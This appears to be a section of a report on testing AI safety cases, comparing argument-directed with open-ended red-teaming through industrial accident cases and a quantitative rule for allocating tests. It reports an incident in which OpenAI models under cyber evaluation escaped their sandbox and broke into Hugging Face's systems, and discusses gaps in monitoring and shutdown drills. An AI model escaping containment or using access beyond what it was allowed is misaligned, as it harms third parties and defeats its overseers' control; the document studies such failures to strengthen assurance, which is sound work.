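Argument-directed testing takes its targets from the assurance argument, so it tends to miss whatever the argument omits or gets wrong. This can happen even when the developer has disclosed every weakness it knows about. To catch some of the problems this testing misses, a team has to reserve part of its effort for open-ended red-teaming. The amount depends on how far the team trusts the argument to cover the places where the system might fail.

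### Four blind spots

If an argument omits a hazard, reviewers have no statement about it to negate. In the running example, suppose someone has stolen a copy of the model. The developer could meet all three deadlines while the attack continued on the thief's computers. The seven-day argument includes no claim about theft, so a team that went through it line by line would have no reason to test how well the developer protects the model's files. A counter-case could include theft, but only if someone on the team thought of it.

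A long analysis can have the same gap. Before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, analysts had written a 472-page risk assessment of the control system for its blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well in an emergency. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, report that the assessment did not consider the true cause of the device's failure, a buckled drill pipe that was hard to cut. They also cite an estimate that in about 20% of accidents, a safety activity failed to identify a hazard it should reasonably have found. Because this is a share of accidents, it doesn't show how many hazards a typical argument omits, but omissions are clearly not rare.

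The second blind spot is any difference between the documented system and the running one. Testers attack the running system, so they will notice a difference in the parts they target, but they can miss one elsewhere. Suppose the safety case lists one service through which customers reach the AI system. The sales team has since opened another for a trial with a large customer, without telling the people who maintain the system diagram. The shutdown drill covers only the listed service, so it passes without testing the new one.

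OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident warns that production environments change rapidly, and that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can open a security gap. Established industries try to keep up with changes to a system by maintaining its safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises safety cases for frontier AI because they concentrate on the moment of deployment.

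A team that tests each sub-claim separately will miss failures that arise only when parts that are acceptable on their own combine. Suppose the monitoring desk locks all staff accounts when it detects a serious attack, and the emergency protocol requires engineers to sign in before they can take the AI system offline. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they mean that detecting an attack prevents the shutdown. The replays for D1 would still pass, and so would a shutdown drill that began with a written report and didn't lock the accounts.

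An argument with 20 sub-claims offers 20 targets, but it also has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. No team can test all of these combinations, and the diagram rarely shows which ones matter. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* raises a related objection to proposals for a separate safety case for pretraining, the first stage of training a model, because the stages of development affect one another.

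Finally, testers who read the argument may start to see the system the way the argument's writers do. Rae and Alexander describe an Australian government programme that paid for home insulation in 2009 and 2010. Four installers died during the programme. People at early meetings discussed training and the risk of electrocution, but after several risk workshops, the project's risk register left out training and workplace safety. Auditors then looked mainly for fraud. People working from that register would have had little reason to check how an installer fastened metal foil near electrical wiring.

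A shared view also affects how people interpret results. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding. The pressure rose when it should have stayed at zero, so the test had failed. The crew explained the rise as a harmless "bladder effect", ran a different version of the test, and accepted that as a pass although another reading still showed high pressure. In the running example, the argument is about attackers who misuse the AI system. If the system started an attack by itself, testers who think in those terms might dismiss it as a technical fault.

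### When a test can't reveal the fault

Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people more confidence than its ability to reveal real problems justifies. In one of their examples, the company that made the Boeing 787's batteries scanned each one for stray debris and wrinkles in the cells, and rejected fewer than 1%. After two battery failures in January 2013, investigators found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show either defect. When they took apart batteries already in service, they found numerous defects.

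The manufacturer had also driven a nail through a battery cell to cause a short circuit. It concluded from this single documented test that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to others or start a fire, and this conclusion influenced the design of the battery's enclosure and the risk assessment. The aircraft's safety assessment put the chance of a cell venting with smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours, but both failures happened within the first 52,000 hours. Boeing and the American aviation regulator had reviewed the analysis without finding the mistake.

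Probative blindness is a property of a particular activity, carried out by particular people at a particular time, so the term applies to individual testing campaigns and not to argument-directed testing as a method. If the developer passes the tests for D1 and D2, people will naturally become more confident that the system is safe, even though the campaign has zero detection power for a stolen copy of the model, however well the testers do their work. As a simple precaution, testers can list the most serious faults that the test could not reveal before they start, so that decision makers see the list next to the result.

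Rae and Alexander studied four accidents, which they chose because mistaken beliefs about safety had played a significant part, and they identified the blind activities in hindsight. The cases show that probative blindness happens in well-funded organisations with elaborate safety procedures, but not how often it happens in projects that never have an accident.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the military's Board of Inquiry thought the fuel had most probably escaped during air-to-air refuelling. The hot pipe was part of a duct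 that carried hot air between engines, and a summary from the Society of Petroleum Engineers notes that the duct ran close to the fuel pipes. Hot ducts and fuel pipes are both normal parts of an aircraft, but placing them so close together created the danger.

The defence company BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers.

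According to the executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These included hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire at the duct, which nobody had assessed properly.

Reading the safety case would therefore have pointed towards the fault, since H73 was on the list of hazards. A reviewer who followed each path down to its evidence would have got to H73 and found the question unsettled. A fire that could destroy the aircraft would have ranked near the top by reach. But so many hazards were unfinished that a reviewer with little time might not have got to this one. The review also found errors of risk categorisation, so the ratings in the document were a poor guide to what to read first.

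Reading the document would also have shown only that the question was open. Someone still had to examine an aircraft to find out whether escaping fuel could reach the hot duct. Argument-directed testing recommends this order, reading first and then examining, and here it would probably have worked better than a search that ignored the document.

According to the review, nobody followed up the open hazards because the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", having flown successfully for 30 years. Anyone who believed this would have seen an open hazard as unfinished paperwork, and an independent adviser who shared the belief would not have challenged that view. A long record of safe flying is weak evidence about the risk of a rare fire, especially as parts age. Without the assumption, the organisations would have had to close the hazards before relying on the safety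 case. A red team briefed by the same people could easily have adopted it too.

### What OpenAI assumed about isolation

In July 2026, several OpenAI models got out of the environment that was supposed to contain them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It is unclear whether there was any assurance argument for a red team to read.

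OpenAI had assumed that this environment would keep the models off the open internet, and still called it "highly isolated" in its first account after the attack (OpenAI, 2026). The company also intended its agents to be isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. According to the technical report, the controls balanced security against usefulness, based on OpenAI's "understanding of the threat at the time".

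OpenAI does not appear to have published an argument that the isolation would hold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) says that the company documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that justification might stop being valid, but the processes it describes apply to released models and, for some risks, to models used internally. OpenAI may have an internal document about its evaluation environments. If it does not, the isolation was an assumption, and the incident was not the failure of a safety argument.

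OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated this sandbox", but doesn't explain what the tests covered. Either they did not include the conditions that arose in July, or they included them and failed to reveal the weakness. The public evidence therefore supports calling at most only part of the assumption untested, namely that the isolation would hold against models this capable working together.

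OpenAI also had evidence against the assumption before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, staff followed up an alert and traced unusual activity to a cyber evaluation, but the on-call responders advised that it did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

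Whether this was probative blindness depends on what the decision makers believed. Rae and Alexander distinguish it from cases that are "neither blind nor safe", in which an activity makes people aware of a danger but they don't respond effectively. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents in early July did not know the significance of what the agents had been doing. If so, the earlier investigations left their beliefs unchanged, which is closer to blindness. For the staff who first saw the agents' activity, either description could fit.

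A written claim might have made the May observation harder to overlook. If OpenAI had recorded the claim that no agent can reach the internet from an environment configured without internet access, one confirmed case would have refuted it and left every conclusion that relied on it unsupported until someone repaired the environment.

An argument about deployment would have been much less useful. A red team that took its targets from the seven-day argument, for instance, would have tested the monitoring desk and the executives but not the evaluation environment. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap, since it did not cover the evaluations in which the attack began. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had focused on internal deployments and its main training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work, and had not monitored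 every run that used tools. Any ranking of risks, including one drawn from an assurance argument, can leave the same kind of gap if it is wrong.

### Directed and random testing

Software researchers have studied a simpler version of the same choice since the 1980s. Testers can divide the situations a program will face into regions and decide how many tests each region gets, or they can draw tests at random from all the situations. If region *i* has failure rate θ*ᵢ* and receives *nᵢ* independent tests, the chance of finding at least one failure is

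1 − (1 − θ₁)^*n*₁ × (1 − θ₂)^*n*₂ × …

With *n* random tests and an overall failure rate of θ, the chance is 1 − (1 − θ)^*n*.

Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared random testing with testing by region in simulations and found that random testing did nearly as well. Since random tests can be cheaper to produce, random testing could even be the better use of a budget. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) varied the assumptions in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* and reached broadly the same result. Dividing up the situations helped a lot only when some regions had a much higher failure rate than others and the testers could tell which ones.

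Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing Partition Testing Strategies*, derived the conditions under which testing by region does better or worse than random testing. It does best when the failures fill a small region that receives enough tests, and worst when most tests go to regions that contain no failures. If the regions are equal in size and receive equal numbers of tests, testing by region never does worse than random testing.

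Testers can use an assurance argument to choose which regions to test. This helps a great deal if the argument's weak points are where the system fails, but otherwise it can be worse than choosing tests at random.

### A hundred tests

Suppose a team can run 100 tests on a system that fails in 0.5% of situations. The argument's weak points point to a suspect region containing 10% of situations. If all the failures lie in this region, the failure rate there is 5%. If none do, the failure rate in the other 90% is about 0.56%.

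| How the team spends 100 tests | Chance of finding a failure if all failures lie in the suspect region | Chance if none do |
|---|---|---|
| At random across all situations | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| All in the suspect region | 0.99 | 0 |
| Half in the region, half elsewhere | 0.92 | 0.24 |

Moving half the tests out of the region lowers the chance of finding a failure by 7 percentage points if the argument is right and raises it by 24 if the argument is wrong. The loss is small because the first 50 tests in the region would probably have found a failure already.

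The two columns are extremes. Suppose that half the failures lie in the suspect region, so that the failure rate is 2.5% inside it and about 0.28% outside. Putting all 100 tests in the region gives a 0.92 chance of finding a failure, while splitting them evenly between the region and the rest gives 0.75. If the goal is to find a single failure, putting every test in the region is best as long as it contains more than its share of the failures, which here means more than 10%. A team that knew the exact proportion would put every test where failures are most common, but a team that doesn't know it has a reason to divide its tests.

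Finding one failure is a modest goal, though. In the half-and-half case, a team that tests only the region cannot find the failures outside it. Even the best split of 100 tests, with about 39 in the region, gives only a 10% chance of finding at least one failure inside the region and at least one outside it.

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of which testing method worked better. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini, 1998) proposed judging a method by how reliable the system is after the developer repairs what the tests found. Suppose directed tests reveal five flaws that each cause a failure in one situation out of 100,000, and random tests reveal one flaw that causes a failure in one out of 1,000. Repairing the single flaw improves reliability 20 times as much as repairing the other five. A safety team would also have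 to weigh each failure by the harm it could do, since a rare flaw that leads to a disaster may matter more than a common one that doesn't.

### A rule for dividing the effort

Let *t* be the team's trust in the argument's coverage, meaning the probability that all the failures lie in the suspect region. To keep the calculation simple, assume that otherwise none do. If the team puts *m* of its *n* tests in the region, the chance of finding a failure is

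*t*[1 − (1 − *a*)^*m*] + (1 − *t*)[1 − (1 − *b*)^(*n* − *m*)]

where *a* is the failure rate inside the region if the failures are there, and *b* is the rate outside if they are not. In the example, these are 5% and about 0.56%. Each further test in the same place adds less than the one before, so the best split is the point where moving one more test in either direction no longer helps. Setting the derivative to zero gives

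*m* = [ln(*tA* / ((1 − *t*)*B*)) + *nB*] / (*A* + *B*)

with *A* = −ln(1 − *a*) and *B* = −ln(1 − *b*). A result below 0 means no tests in the region, and a result above *n* means all of them.

| Trust in the argument's coverage | Best number of tests in the region | Chance of finding a failure with the best split | With all tests in the region | With an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
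| 0.25 | 30 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 49 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.70 | 64 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 87 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The first row is a check on the rule. The region holds 10% of situations, so a trust of 0.10 means the argument is no better than chance at locating failures, and the rule gives the region 10 of the 100 tests, in proportion to its size. The same split suits a team that refuses to estimate trust and wants the best guaranteed result, because the probability of finding a failure is then at least 0.39 wherever the failures are.

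In this example, the share of tests in the region is close to the trust, so a team that is 70% sure of the argument would keep back about a third of its tests. This rule of thumb works for about 100 tests but fails for much larger or smaller numbers. With 1,000 tests and a trust of 50%, only 137 should go to the region, because those tests will almost certainly have found any failures there. With 12 tests, all should go to the region if trust is above about 17%.

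Under this rule, where a team should aim its tests therefore depends on how many it can run. OpenAI's technical report recommends that organisations continuously use AI agents to attack their own security controls. A team that can run thousands of these attacks should aim most of them away from the argument's weak points, while a team that can run only one shutdown drill should aim it at D2.

All of this depends on assumptions that a real campaign will only partly meet.

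| Assumption | What changes if it is false |
|---|---|
| The failures lie entirely inside the region or entirely outside it. | If they lie on both sides, directed tests usually still find one, but they can't find the rest. |
| The team knows the overall failure rate. | If the rate is 5% instead of 0.5%, the region needs only 11 tests at a trust of 0.50. |
| Tests are independent and typical of the region they come from. | A hundred variations on one attack may amount to a single test. |
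| Every test costs the same and always notices a failure when one occurs. | The team should compare the chance of a finding per hour of work instead of per test. |
| All failures are equally harmful. | A region where failures could be catastrophic deserves more tests than the rule gives it. |
| The team can draw tests from everything outside the region. | Situations that nobody has listed still get no tests. |

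The last assumption is the most doubtful, because testers doing open-ended red-teaming choose attacks they know or find interesting rather than sampling at random. Random sampling will also miss hazards if the list of situations comes from the safety case, because the list will leave out the same hazards as the safety case does.

### Using the reserve

The team rarely knows how much to trust the argument, and people who have just spent weeks reading it may overrate it. Suppose they set their trust at 0.90 when the right figure is 0.50. They aim 87 tests at the region and 13 elsewhere, which gives them a 0.53 chance of finding a failure, compared with 0.58 for an even split. If 0.90 were right, an even split would lower their chance of finding a failure by about 4 percentage points. An even split is a reasonable default for a developer's first campaign of roughly this size.

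Tests outside the region also give the team evidence about coverage, a benefit the formula leaves out. Suppose testers who haven't seen the argument find eight failures, and six of them lie at points the reviewers had marked. The team would estimate that the argument covers 75% of the failures, but with only eight failures the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97%. The estimate is also too high if the testers and reviewers think alike. It is still better than a guess, and the team can use it to divide the next campaign, so keeping back a few tests is useful even when the rule gives zero.

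In the running example, the developer could leave the D2 drill as planned and give two of the eight weeks of replays to a small group that has not read the safety case. The group should spend some of its time on targets picked at random from the operating records, such as night shifts, customers and recent system changes, and check what would happen if an attack began there. Sampling from the records might turn up the unlisted service for the sales trial. The group could spend the rest of its time attacking whatever looked promising, starting with combinations such as the locked accounts.

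Supervised use is another source of surprises. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had seen, then restored limited access. Unplanned findings can improve a safety case in the same way. If the open-ended group finds that a stolen copy would keep running, the reviewers add a claim about theft, and the next campaign can target that claim.

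The rule rests on calculation, and a controlled comparison of argument-directed and open-ended red-teaming would be a better basis for the trust figure. Researchers could give each team a copy of the same system and the same number of hours, but show the safety case to only half the teams. Someone who hasn't read the safety case should plant the flaws, because its author would tend to plant the kinds of flaw it already covers. The researchers would need many teams, because testers vary so much in skill that one good attacker could decide a comparison between two teams. They should also weight each flaw by the harm it could cause, and separately record how many flaws each group found outside the argument.
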